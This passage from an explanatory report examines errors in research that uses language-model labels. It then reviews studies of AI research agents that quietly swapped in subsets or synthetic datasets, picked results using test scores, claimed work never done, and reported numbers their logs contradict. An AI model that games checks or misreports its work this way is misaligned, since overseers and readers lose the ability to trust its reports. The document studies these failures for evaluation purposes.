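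| More or less dialogue | The gap shrinks when the program counts only narration |

Returning to the texts is harder here than it was with *The Seasons*, because Algee-Hewitt thinks readers can't perceive the change. But they can still list the common words whose rates changed most and read the sentences that contain them. If "said" and "I" top the list, dialogue or narration becomes the more likely explanation. The texts are more directly useful with topic models, particularly since a topic may not correspond to anything that has a simple description, as Binder (2016) points out in *Alien Reading*. Binder cites Lisa Rhody's model of poetry, in which a topic beginning "death life heart dead" tracked the language of elegy, including in poems not explicitly about death.

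A scholar can also make a smaller claim that the pattern supports. Shadrova rejects most uses of topic models but accepts one that answered the charge that history journals limit themselves to topics in women's history. The model showed that the topics stayed varied, which was enough to counter the charge without explaining where the variety came from. For Grafton, the pattern supports the claim that the rates of common words changed over fourteen novels, possibly with a jump after the sixth.

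## What errors enter when a language model reads and labels the data?

A person can usually tell whether a speech is hostile to migrants or a book review is ironic, but not for hundreds of thousands of texts, and counting common words doesn't reveal hostility or irony. Researchers now use language models for this instead. They write a prompt that defines the categories, and the model labels each document by sentiment, theme or stance. In Brodén and Samuelsson's collection *Flows & Frictions* (2026), the sociologist Anton Törnberg describes a project that applies this method to about 380,000 Swedish parliamentary speeches from 1994 to 2024. The model tags passages that present migration as a threat or an economic burden, for example, and researchers then examine the tags. Other studies put the labels straight into a chart or a regression, as if they were observations.

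Suppose 20% of newspaper articles are hostile in both an old period and a modern one. A language model finds 90% of the hostile articles in each period. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other articles in the old period and 15% in the modern one, perhaps because it mistakes blunt modern headlines for hostility. The measured rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22% in the old period and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 30% in the modern one. Measured hostility therefore rises by more than a third, although the true rate is the same in both periods.

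If p is the true rate, s the share of true cases that the model finds and f the share of other documents that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is sp + f(1 − p). As long as s and f stay constant, a flat rate stays flat and a real trend only looks weaker. But if f changes by Δf, a flat rate appears to change by Δf(1 − p), which is 8 points here. Labelling more articles doesn't remove this error, and a test of overall accuracy doesn't reveal it, because the model is right about 94% of the old articles and 86% of the modern ones, and the average of 90% seems acceptable.

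### Accurate labels can mislead more than sloppy ones

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated the problem with 10,000 patient records. The question was whether a new drug causes an adverse reaction, and the true effect in the regression was 1.0. They then replaced the true record of who had a reaction with labels from three imaginary labellers:

| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
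| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly missed reactions in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly missed reactions in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller produced the estimate closest to the true value. Random labelling errors pull an estimate towards zero, but errors that differ between the groups being compared can push it in either direction.

Real models differ in the same way. Yang and Wang reanalysed a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American pupils, whose essays human graders had scored. The programme's effect was 0.44 with the human scores, but between 0.19 and 0.35 when eight language models scored the same essays with the same rubric. The programme still appeared to work with every model's scores. In a study of Russian state television, human coding showed that the news mentioned Russian officials more often in connection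 with good economic news than with bad, but labels from two of eight models reversed that result.

### How often the conclusion changes

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured the risk on a much larger scale. They define "LLM hacking" as reaching a wrong conclusion because of how someone set up the language model, whether on purpose or by accident. They ran 18 models on 37 labelling tasks from published social science, with five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for instance that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one reached with human labels.

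Labels from GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that human labels showed and reversed the direction of another 4%. Baumann and colleagues combine these figures into an overall risk of 31%. The smallest models had a risk of about 50%, barely below the 53% for random labels.

A researcher who chooses the model and prompt to get a particular answer can introduce much more error. For 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98% of cases and at least one reversed it in 68%. The 94% is less surprising than it looks, because eighteen models with five prompts each allow ninety attempts, and ninety independent tests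 on pure noise would almost always yield a false positive. The 26% is more worrying because it applies to an honest researcher who tries only one set-up.

Careful prompting helped very little. Prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that the analysis could explain, compared with 21% for the task itself. Larger models did better, with diminishing returns. Conclusions were least reliable when the result was close to the significance threshold. The most effective remedy was to have people label some of the texts and use only those labels. With only 100 human labels, false positives fell to around 10%, and with 1,000 the overall risk fell to about 20%. Statistical corrections that combine human and model labels also reduced false positives, but they missed many more real differences.

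In a reply on his blog, *Language Model Hacking*, the computer scientist Dallas Card accepts that the choice of model and prompt can change results widely, but questions the error rates. The study treats human labels as the truth, although a good model may be more reliable than a bored crowd worker. More than half of the hypotheses didn't come from the datasets' own information about the texts, such as an author's sex. Many of these compared texts with and without a certain word, and that word can itself influence the model's label. A significance threshold also exaggerates small disagreements, because a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a changed conclusion. The study doesn't report how often a second team of human coders would have reached wrong conclusions about the same hypotheses, so it's unclear how much of the 31% is specific to models.

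*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a defence against tuning a prompt until it gives the desired result. Researchers publish their full procedure in advance, then run it on the next suitable model that a company releases, for which they can't have tuned the prompt. In two tasks where the true answer was known, this would have stopped 74% and 73% of the false results. One task asked which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and a set-up counted as manipulated if it picked the second day at least 53% of the time. Tossing a coin for each of 100 pairs would reach 53% in about 31% of attempts, so some of the false results may have been luck that would have disappeared anyway. The protocol also can't stop an error that the next model shares with the current one.

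### Ten set-ups against the human coders

Newer models still have this problem. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, repeated three labelling tasks with models up to GPT-5.5. In one task, the models decided which tweets by American legislators were uncivil. The human labels showed Republicans as slightly less uncivil than Democrats after adjusting for chamber and gender. All ten generative model set-ups showed Republicans as more uncivil, and eight of the ten results were statistically significant. On newspaper articles about political threats, GPT-5.5 came very close to the human result, while some other models overstated it. The best models also came close on campaign advertisements.

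Agreement among the ten models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On average, two generative models both mislabeled 52% of the tweets that at least one of them mislabeled. If their errors were unrelated, that overlap would have been about 13%. The five best set-ups all mislabeled the same 298 tweets, about a tenth of the total, so a majority vote among them would not have corrected any of those.

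RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, matched the human result on party. But Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had trained it on the human labels, so it would also have learned any leniency towards Republicans that the coders had. The data show that people and generative models disagree in a way that depends on party, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera assume that the people are right. New coders could test that assumption by judging the disputed tweets with names and other signs of party removed.

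Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, argue that human labels should not automatically be treated as correct when a model's labels differ. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and labelled them under the same written rules as 13 models and 165 crowd workers. Twelve of the models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another; the exception was a weak, older model. The models also disagreed most on the texts that people disagreed about, and clearer rules increased agreement for both. GPT-5.5 had helped to draft the rules, which might have favoured the models, but the main findings held for three studies whose texts were labelled under the original rules.

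This is consistent with the result on tweets, because a model can agree with a person 85% of the time, as often as another person would, while most of its disagreements fall on one party's tweets. In a comparison between parties, the direction of the disagreements matters more than their number.

### Correcting the estimate with a random sample

If people label a random sample of the documents, researchers can estimate the model's average error and subtract it. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes two versions from 2023, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning (DSL). For a simple percentage, the basic calculation is:

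corrected estimate = the model's average over all documents + the average of (human label − model label) in the sample

Suppose a model labels each document in a corpus 1 for hostile or 0 for not hostile, and it labels 30% of them hostile. People check 500 randomly chosen documents and find 60 false positives and 15 false negatives. The average difference between the human and model labels is (15 − 60)/500 = −9 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 21%.

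The margin of error is calculated from the same 500 documents. The difference is −1 for 60 of them, +1 for 15 and 0 for the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 0.377. Dividing that by √500 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 3.3 points, if the corpus is large enough to ignore the uncertainty in the 30%.

The human labels alone would have given an estimate almost as precise. If people called 21% of the 500 documents hostile, the margin of error without the model would be 3.6 points. Having the model label the entire corpus therefore improved the estimate only as much as hand-labelling about 85 more documents would have. A better model, with 15 false positives and 10 false negatives, would reduce the margin to 2.0 points, which would take more than 1,600 human labels to match.

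A bad model makes the estimate less precise than it would be with human labels alone. When Timoneda and Vallejo Vera hand-labelled 10% of the tweets, those labels alone gave a 95% interval 0.25 wide for the party difference. Adding a generative model's labels and correcting them with DSL widened the interval to 0.30 with the best set-up and 0.46 with the worst. This may partly explain why corrections did worse than human labels alone in the earlier study, a result that puzzled Card. Combining three models brought the width back to about 0.25, which was still no better than using only the human labels.

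Some methods use the data to choose a weight, w, for the model's labels. The estimate is the average of the human labels in the sample, plus w times the model's corpus average minus its sample average. Setting w = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting w = 0 leaves the model's labels out. If the model also labeled 30% of the 500 checked documents hostile, the best weight is about 0.56 and the margin falls to 2.8 points.

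For a regression, DSL replaces each document's raw label with a corrected one. In its simplest form, an unchecked document keeps the model's label, and a checked one gets the model's label plus (human label − model label)/π, where π is the document's chance of being selected for checking. If people check 500 documents out of 50,000, π is 1%, so each checked false positive gets 1 − 100 = −99 and each checked false negative gets 0 + 100 = 100. These values make no sense for a single document, but the corrected labels average to 21% over the corpus.

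To measure a trend, researchers need to check enough documents in each period to estimate that period's errors separately. In the opening example, subtracting one average error from both periods would leave the false 8-point rise intact. If people checked 500 articles per period, they would find about 20 false positives and 10 false negatives in the old period, and about 60 and 10 in the modern one. Correcting each period for its own errors gives a rate of 20% in both, which removes the false rise. But the margin of error on the change is 3.8 points, so researchers could easily miss a real rise of 3 points.

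### What the correction can't repair

The sample has to be random. The researcher may check some kinds of document more often than others, as long as every document has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that checking the most recent, the most ambiguous or the easiest documents breaks the correction. The coders should not see the model's labels while they work, because they may simply accept them.

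*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that experts label 5–10% of the corpus, but the number of documents they label matters much more than the share. For the Swedish speeches, 5–10% would be 19,000 to 38,000, far more than are needed to estimate a single percentage. For a corpus of 200 documents, it would be only 10 to 20, which is far too few.

The correction moves the estimate towards whatever the human coders would have found. If those coders wrongly call an extra 5 in every 100 modern articles hostile, the corrected chart will show a 5-point rise that never happened. More checking by the same coders would only give a more precise estimate of the false rise. Comparing their labels with those of a separately trained group can reveal whether the result depends on who did the coding.

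Two recent proposals try to avoid treating one set of labels as the truth. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines three or more imperfect labels for each document. Any such method must assume something about how the labels' errors are related, which is a problem when models share so many errors. Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among models to find ambiguous texts and report a range of possible results. The range reflects ambiguity, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

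The correction can't fix an unrepresentative corpus either. The corrected 21% describes only the documents in the archive, so a change in the mix of documents can produce a false trend even if every label is right.

### Old words and modern meanings

Errors are especially likely to be uneven in historical texts. A preacher who wrote of God's "awful majesty" meant that it inspired awe, but a model that relies on the modern sense may label the sermon negative. This error would become rarer as the old sense faded, so sermons would seem to grow more positive over time.

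*Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), an economic history paper, describes a related problem with concepts. A model trained on modern text places "phlogiston", a substance that chemists once thought was released during burning, far from other scientific terms. A measure based on that distance could make a serious chemistry paper from the 1770s look unscientific.

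The most direct evidence of a false trend comes from weather records. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) gave six language models 702 quotations from German chronicles, newspapers and official records written between 1500 and 2000. The models scored each month's temperature from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm), and the researchers compared these scores with an index compiled by climate historians. On average, all six models scored too cold before 1800 and too warm afterwards. Their errors shifted toward warmth by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century, which adds 0.65 to 1.7 points of false warming over five centuries. The date explained only 1–5% of the variation in the errors, so the pattern would go unnoticed in a few quotations but would still tilt a long-term average.

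Creanga and Dinu suspect that the models assume a warmer world because they learned from modern text. The slope hardly changed when the researchers removed explicit dates from the quotations and retested four of the models. Their explanation is incomplete, because an assumption applied equally to every quotation would shift all the scores by the same amount without creating a slope. The slope could come from old spelling, which still indicates roughly when a text was written, or from changes in the kinds of sources over the centuries. Whatever the cause, a climate historian who charted these scores would exaggerate the warming.

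Old language also makes errors more common. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with hand labels for emotion and irony in 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books. The model often differed from the human coder, missing historical context and misreading rhetorical devices. In a separate exercise, a classifier's accuracy at detecting emotion fell steadily as a language model rewrote passages in more archaic English. Genuine old texts are probably even harder. So in a study that covers several centuries, both s and f are likely to change with the date of the text.

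One possible remedy is a model trained only on texts from the period. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) tentatively concludes that reliably simulating historical perspectives may require such a model, although it studied how models write rather than how they label. For the German weather records, a model trained from scratch on historical German, then trained further on the task, did no better than chance, with a correlation of −0.02. A simple method based on word frequencies reached 0.32. Training on a period's vocabulary is evidently not enough, and old texts are scarce.

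A language model can introduce anachronisms before any labelling if it is first used to repair badly scanned text. Brodén, Samuelsson and Alfter used GPT-4o to repair scans of Swedish book reviews from 1905–1906. The repaired text was closer to the printed page than the raw scan was, but they call it a retouching because the model fills gaps with probable words.

Human coders can misread old words too, so the people who label the sample need to know the period. In the same collection, Antske Fokkens and Eleanor Smith recommend testing whether a tool's errors interfere with the hypothesis. For a claim about change over time, researchers would compare the tool's error rates between periods before looking at the trend.

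### Texts the model already knows

A model's training data may contain many copies of a famous novel, along with reviews, study guides and plot summaries. When the model labels a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* as ironic or not, it can draw on two centuries of commentary on Jane Austen's irony. For a forgotten novel from the same year, it has only the passage. A study that finds more irony in famous novels may therefore be measuring how much critics have written about them. Since the famous novels in a corpus are unlikely to be spread evenly over time, this error can also produce a false trend in irony over time.

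*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) calls this kind of labelling a memory shortcut. One way to detect it is to remove the evidence. Experimenters did something similar with the tendon data, and agents still named the right gene without the data needed to identify it. If a model keeps labelling a passage ironic after someone has replaced the ironic sentences with neutral ones, it isn't relying on those sentences. Another test is to change the names of characters and places, which makes a book harder to recognise. Neither test is perfect, because the model may still recognise the author from the style.

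A random human-labelled sample corrects errors from memory like any others, as long as the model has never seen the human labels. Published datasets often include their labels, which may be in the training data. In the example with 500 checked documents, a model that had memorised the labels would reproduce them exactly, so the average difference would be zero and the estimate would stay at 30% instead of falling to 21%. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera avoided this when they trained RoBERTa by always labelling a document with a version of the model that had not trained on that document's label. Nobody can do that with a commercial model whose training data are secret, so the safest sample is one that people label afresh and keep offline until the analysis is finished.

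## How often do AI research systems report findings their own work does not support?

In tests so far, AI research systems have often written papers with claims that their own data, code or logs don't support. The rate depends heavily on the model and on how strict the test is. These systems also decide which data to use and which result to report, decisions that a researcher still makes when a language model only labels documents.

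### Four faults on a made-up task

Luo and colleagues, who found post-hoc selection in The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, also tested both systems for three other faults: choosing easy benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods), leakage from the test data, and misuse of metrics. They invented a new task for the tests, since a system might do well on a familiar one because its language model had seen the answers in training. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". The system has to develop a program that learns to apply the rule from examples.

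One test of how the systems choose benchmarks used 20 specially made datasets of increasing difficulty, with random five-letter names. Each system had to pick four from a list that showed the best score earlier methods had supposedly reached on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones. Difficulty did not affect Agent Laboratory's choices. In 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, whose order changed from run to run. A random choice would do that about once in 4,845 runs. The scores did affect The AI Scientist's choices. The share drawn from the easiest of five difficulty levels was 18% without scores, about what chance would give, and 47% with them.

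To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped a random 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data without telling the systems. A program that has learned the true rule perfectly will be marked wrong on every flipped label, so it can't score above 80% or 70%, respectively. A higher score suggests that the program had access to the test labels.

Each system did 20 runs. One of Agent Laboratory's runs and five of The AI Scientist's went over the limit, and three of The AI Scientist's scored 100%. Both systems had changed the data rather than looked at the test labels. The AI Scientist had used only part of the dataset or generated a new one. A perfect score is practically impossible when 20% of the labels are wrong, so in the runs that scored 100% it must have tested its programs on data of its own. Agent Laboratory used a subset and scored 71% against a limit of 70%, which can happen by luck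 because the share of flipped labels in a random 500 test items has a standard deviation of 2 points. In another run it invented a dataset, according to its logs to make training faster. Agent Laboratory disclosed neither change in its papers, and The AI Scientist sometimes left such changes out of its papers too.

These scores are closer to data artifacts than to fabrication. The program did score 100%, but on a different file from the one the reader has in mind. Someone would have to check which data the program loaded to see the problem.

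For the metrics test, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many different colours. They then corrupted some test labels so that one version came out 3 to 5 points higher than the other for a simple baseline program. A system that picked metrics to flatter its results would report the higher one. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the prompt. When the prompt listed the shape version first, it reported only that version in all 20 runs. When the colour version came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape version, which the corruption favoured, but three runs are too few to show a pattern. The AI Scientist reported neither version in 16 of its 40 runs and used other measures, such as training loss, which describes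 how well a program fits its training examples.

The test of post-hoc selection went as follows. Researchers normally use validation data to choose between methods and save the test data for one final measurement. Luo and colleagues took five attempts from each of 20 projects, ranked so that the best attempt on the training and validation data was also the best on the test data. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else alone. A system that ignores test scores when it chooses would pick the same attempts as before. Each system made 200 choices in each condition:

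| Attempt chosen | Test scores | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best in training and validation | Original | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best in training and validation | Reversed | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | Original | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst in training and validation | Reversed | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Test scores rarely contradict validation scores this badly in practice, so the percentages measure how much the systems rely on test scores, not how many of their papers are wrong. The harm in an ordinary project may be small. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are unrelated. Reporting the best of the five scores overstates accuracy by about half a percentage point on average with 10,000 test items, and by almost 4 points with a subset of 200. Picking the best score therefore does more harm in a system that also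 tends to shrink its test data.

A reader could allow for this if the paper gave the number of attempts. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveys 24 such systems. Of these, 67% report how many attempts they made and how they chose among them, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces that would let an outsider check.

Nihar Shah presented these results in May 2026 at the World Conferences on Research Integrity in Vancouver. His talk drew on the 2025 experiments, though news coverage made the results sound like a new study. Library Learning Space (2026) relayed a report that the systems had made up data and run experiments repeatedly while reporting only the best outcome. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* said the systems "fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected". NDTV's claim is stronger than what Luo and colleagues wrote.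 They described undisclosed synthetic datasets, attributed them to a preference for quick solutions, and found no deliberate misuse of metrics.

Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told reporters that the findings were worth taking seriously and that such tools carry plenty of disclaimers about human oversight. Jeff Clune, a developer of The AI Scientist, said his team doesn't advocate publishing the outputs as they are. That fairly describes how they want people to use the systems, but Shah said the faults took "a lot of sleuthing" to find. A user who oversees the work by reading the finished paper would probably miss them.

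### Fifteen problems from national laboratories

The systems in those experiments ran on models that are now old. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave newer agents much harder work in *Into the Unknown*. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. One problem is to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to test a hypothesis about how people perceive colour differences.

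Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, had internet access and powerful computers, and faced no time limit. If it stopped, the experimenters restarted it and asked it to review its own work, for up to five rounds. It had to hand in a paper, the code and the logs. Nine agents each tried all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions.

A submission had to meet three conditions:

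1. Integrity. The paper contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims. Every number, for example, has to trace back to an entry in the logs.
2. Completeness. The agent has handed in everything that the task asked for.
3. Sufficiency. The work reaches the standard that the scientist set in advance.

The agents could read all the requirements before they started. No submission met all three conditions. Only one was complete, none reached the scientist's standard, and 114 failed on integrity. Three agents produced all the submissions that passed the integrity condition:

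| Agent | Passed every integrity check | Passed at least 90% of them | Average share of checks passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 98% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 89% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 90% |
| Each of the other six | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 54–67% |

In 90 submissions the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had never done. Many submissions had several of these problems. In 23, the agent had used held-out data while developing its method. This leakage can create a false pattern in the results, whereas most of the other failures concern how the agent described its work.

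The all-or-nothing rule explains some of the failures. A paper that had to pass 40 checks, with a 98% chance of passing each, would have only a 45% chance of passing them all. But the six weakest agents on average failed at least a third of the checks, so their papers would have failed under any reasonable rule.

Lee and colleagues also cite a high rate from an earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of tasks.

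### A checker that couldn't find the missing runs

Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 submissions, covering all nine agents, to see what went wrong. In 58 of them, the agent was too lenient in checking its own work. For instance, Claude-Fable-5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the launch script included only one setting for each family. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but copied the list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 out of 41 complete while four planned runs were missing, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews.

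In 34 of the 64, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and stopped trying to meet it. For example, GPT-5.6-Sol was developing a new way to describe an atom's surroundings in simulations of metals. Its method beat the existing one on one split of the data, but lost when fitted to the full dataset and did worse on all three of the other metals in the task. The agent acknowledged this and based the paper on the results it had. Lee and colleagues count this as a weakness because the agent gave up on the task, but it isn't a case of an unsupported finding, because the agent openly reported where its method lost, as it should have.

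In 21, the agent reduced the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. This misleads readers only if the paper doesn't mention it.

Among submissions by the same agent, the time spent had no clear relationship with the share of integrity checks passed.

### Right about the particles, wrong about the light

A patient reader could find most of these failures by comparing the paper with the code and logs. An agent can also report accurate numbers and give a false explanation for them. Eulig (2026) studied this in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, using a physics problem with a known good solution.

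The agents simulated muons and electrons passing a light detector embedded in ice. Each particle gives off a flash of light, and the detector records when each photon arrives. The agents had to find out whether they could use the arrival times to tell muons from electrons.

One good measure is the early fraction, the number of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first one, divided by the total number. When the particle passes 10 metres from the detector, the early fraction averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. A muon travels in a straight line and one short stretch of its track sends light directly at the detector, so the light pulse has a sharp leading edge. The light from an electron is more spread out in time.

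Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times with each of four prompts, and counted the runs in which the result held up under the conditions the agent had presented but the explanation contradicted the agent's own data or claimed too much generality:

| What the prompt contained | Right result, wrong mechanism |
| --- | --- |
| Only the research question and practical details | 3 of 5 |
| Five compulsory steps, including "what could be wrong" | 0 of 5 |
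| The formula for the early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 |
| Background information with one false claim | 1 of 5 |

None of the agents with the open prompt settled on the early fraction. Three of them computed a similar-looking measure, the share of photons that arrive in the first 20–25% of the event's own time range. At 10 metres this averages 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so it separates them well. The agents attributed this to electrons producing a more compact burst with more of its light at the leading edge. But the one-nanosecond fraction on the same events shows that muons have the sharper edge.

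The agents' measure mostly responded to brightness, so for a claim about leading edges, the difference it showed between electron and muon events is a data artifact. At 10 metres, the median electron event has 114 photons and the median muon event has 14. If each photon had a 2% chance of arriving very late, 90% of events with 114 photons would include at least one late photon, compared with only 25% of events with 14. A single late photon lengthens the event's time range, and the first quarter of that longer range then includes nearly all the other photons.

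Held-out data from 10 metres don't reveal this because the electrons in them are just as bright. At 25 metres, both particles leave only about four photons, so the brightness difference disappears and the measure averages 0.51 for both.

Eulig therefore suggests turning the agent's explanation into a prediction about conditions the agent didn't use to support its claim, and checking the direction of the difference under those conditions. This caught four of the seven wrong-mechanism cases across all the models tested. The other three were the ones with the brightness problem, which Eulig caught by calculating the one-nanosecond fraction, but that requires already knowing the right measure. Because the checks came after the cases had been identified, catching all seven is weak evidence of how well the checks would work on new ones.

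All five agents given the false claim that electrons have the larger early fraction rejected it after looking at their data. One of them then chose a different measure, the overall spread of the arrival times, and defended it by saying that the geometry of the muon's track spreads its light over 10–15 nanoseconds. The agent's own table gave 6.7 nanoseconds at 10 metres. An agent that catches an error in its instructions may still fail to check its own explanation as carefully.

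Eulig also ran two Gemini 2.5 models once with each prompt, and three of those eight runs had a wrong mechanism. Two of the three came from the five-step prompt, which had produced none with Claude. Eulig classified all the runs alone and claims only that the problem exists. The numbers are small, and three cases in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

### Evidence that agents gathered and didn't use

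In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, from routine molecular simulations to identifying unknown metal ions in a solution. For a sample of the runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgment, update or commitment, and marked which steps depended on which.

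In 68% of these records, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 53% it stated a hypothesis but never tested it, and in 71% it never updated a belief. In 26% it revised a belief because evidence had refuted it, and in only 7% it used several independent tests on one hypothesis.

The 68% is easy to overinterpret because it is a share of records, not of evidence, so a long record with one unused result can count. Unused evidence was most common (82%) in routine domains, where the best agents scored almost perfectly when given detailed instructions, and least common (60%) in domains that depend on testing hypotheses, where agents did much worse. This suggests that agents didn't need many of the results they ignored. The 71% is also ambiguous, because an agent whose first idea was right has nothing to update.

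The figure for untested hypotheses is more worrying, rising to 63% in domains where testing hypotheses is the whole task. An agent that skips the test there has no good reason to believe its answer, even when the answer is correct. In those domains, the agents also had less than a 10% chance of solving the same problem in all of four separate attempts.

The labels seem sound. On 25 records, Claude agreed with the human annotators 96% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators agreed with one another (93%). However, an expert had first revised the instructions until the labels matched the expert's own reading.

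Ríos-García and colleagues also had agents continue from part of a successful earlier run. One or two good steps were enough to improve results on routine tasks, but on harder tasks agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution. The software around the model made little difference, so they think better training of the model itself is the likely remedy. This dependence on the model also limits how far their results apply, because the three models they tested, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, are all well behind current ones.

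### Planting a flaw to see who notices

Most audits of AI research systems measure misreporting. *RIDAR* (2026), a tool that searches an agent's work for integrity violations, found an average of 17.6 violations per project when agents did research from start to finish. Manipulated reporting and inflated contributions made up 57.6% of the violations it found across all task types. An agent could avoid all of these violations and still report a data artifact as a real finding.

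To measure whether agents catch artifacts, experimenters have to put a known flaw in the data and record how the agent responds. Tests like this seem to be much rarer. Huang and colleagues planted faults in biology tasks, and *InquiTree* inserted false results into long research projects. *RADAR* tests whether models notice visible defects in tables without being told to look for them, and varies the table size and the type of defect.

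A good test also needs clean versions of the same data, because an agent that ends every report with a warning about data quality would catch all the planted flaws. Suppose an agent flags 80% of flawed datasets but also 60% of clean ones, and one real dataset in ten has the flaw. Only 13% of its warnings would be right, and users would soon learn to ignore them.

The wrong labels that Luo and colleagues planted could have served as such a test. In one of Agent Laboratory's runs, the program scored 99.6% on clean training data and 79.8% on test data with 20% of the labels flipped. A careful researcher might wonder why a nearly perfect program scored almost exactly 80% on the test data. But the prompt had given 80% as the best known score, so the result may have looked like success. Luo and colleagues recorded the accuracy but not whether the system suspected the labels.

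Ordinary data-analysis benchmarks can't fill the gap, because agents can often answer the questions without the data, as they did with the tendon gene. *DSGym* (2026) reports that withholding the data files from agents cut performance by 87% on one benchmark, but by only 44% and 41% on two others.

The benchmarks can also be wrong. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes 12 defects among the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench, all of which the benchmark's makers confirmed. Some made a task impossible to solve, and others caused the scoring program to reject correct solutions, so an agent may fail such a task without having made a mistake.

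### How far to trust the rates

Models are changing so fast that any rate goes out of date within months. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude-Opus-4.8 and Claude-Opus-5 passed the integrity condition on none of the 15 problems and Claude-Opus-5.5 on four, while OpenAI's models went from six to eleven. Luo and colleagues' 2025 experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often a current system misreports its work. It is less clear whether wrong explanations are also becoming rarer, because nobody has repeated Eulig's experiment with newer models. More honest reporting wouldn't have prevented the agents' mistake on the brightness problem, because their reports matched their conclusions.

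The task sets are small and similar. Luo and colleagues used two systems and one artificial task, Eulig used one simulation, and all 15 problems from the national laboratories need only a computer. GPT-6-Astra passed 11 of 15, which is compatible with a true pass rate between about 45% and 92%.

GPT-6-Astra judged the submissions in *Into the Unknown* and also ranked first. It may have favored its own work, and the checks on the judge don't fully rule this out. Lee and colleagues asked the original scientists to assess papers by three agents, and the judge agreed with all 41 of their verdicts on whether a paper had achieved its goal. But none of those papers came from GPT-6-Astra, and the scientists weren't asked to compare the papers with their logs, as the integrity condition requires. Claude-Opus-5.5 graded 52 submissions as a second judge, but that comparison measured only how consistently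 each judge repeated its own grades. A simple remedy would be to have people recheck the integrity verdicts on a random sample of submissions, including GPT-6-Astra's.

Most of the 114 failures are probably real, because the weaker agents failed so many separate checks. The judge's self-preference could more easily have affected the ranking at the top.

The biggest gap is the lack of a human comparison. People also try several analyses and report the best one, and reviewers seldom see their logs. Some of the requirements in *Into the Unknown* are stricter than normal practice. For example, 128 of the 135 submissions failed to provide adequate files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation or a training log for every random seed. Few published papers include these. Applying such rules to existing human papers would be unfair because the agents knew the rules and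 the human researchers didn't. A fair comparison would give some of the same 15 problems to postdoctoral researchers, with the same instructions and the same duty to keep logs, and have all the papers assessed by judges who don't know which ones people wrote.

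## Which tests separate a real effect from an artifact?

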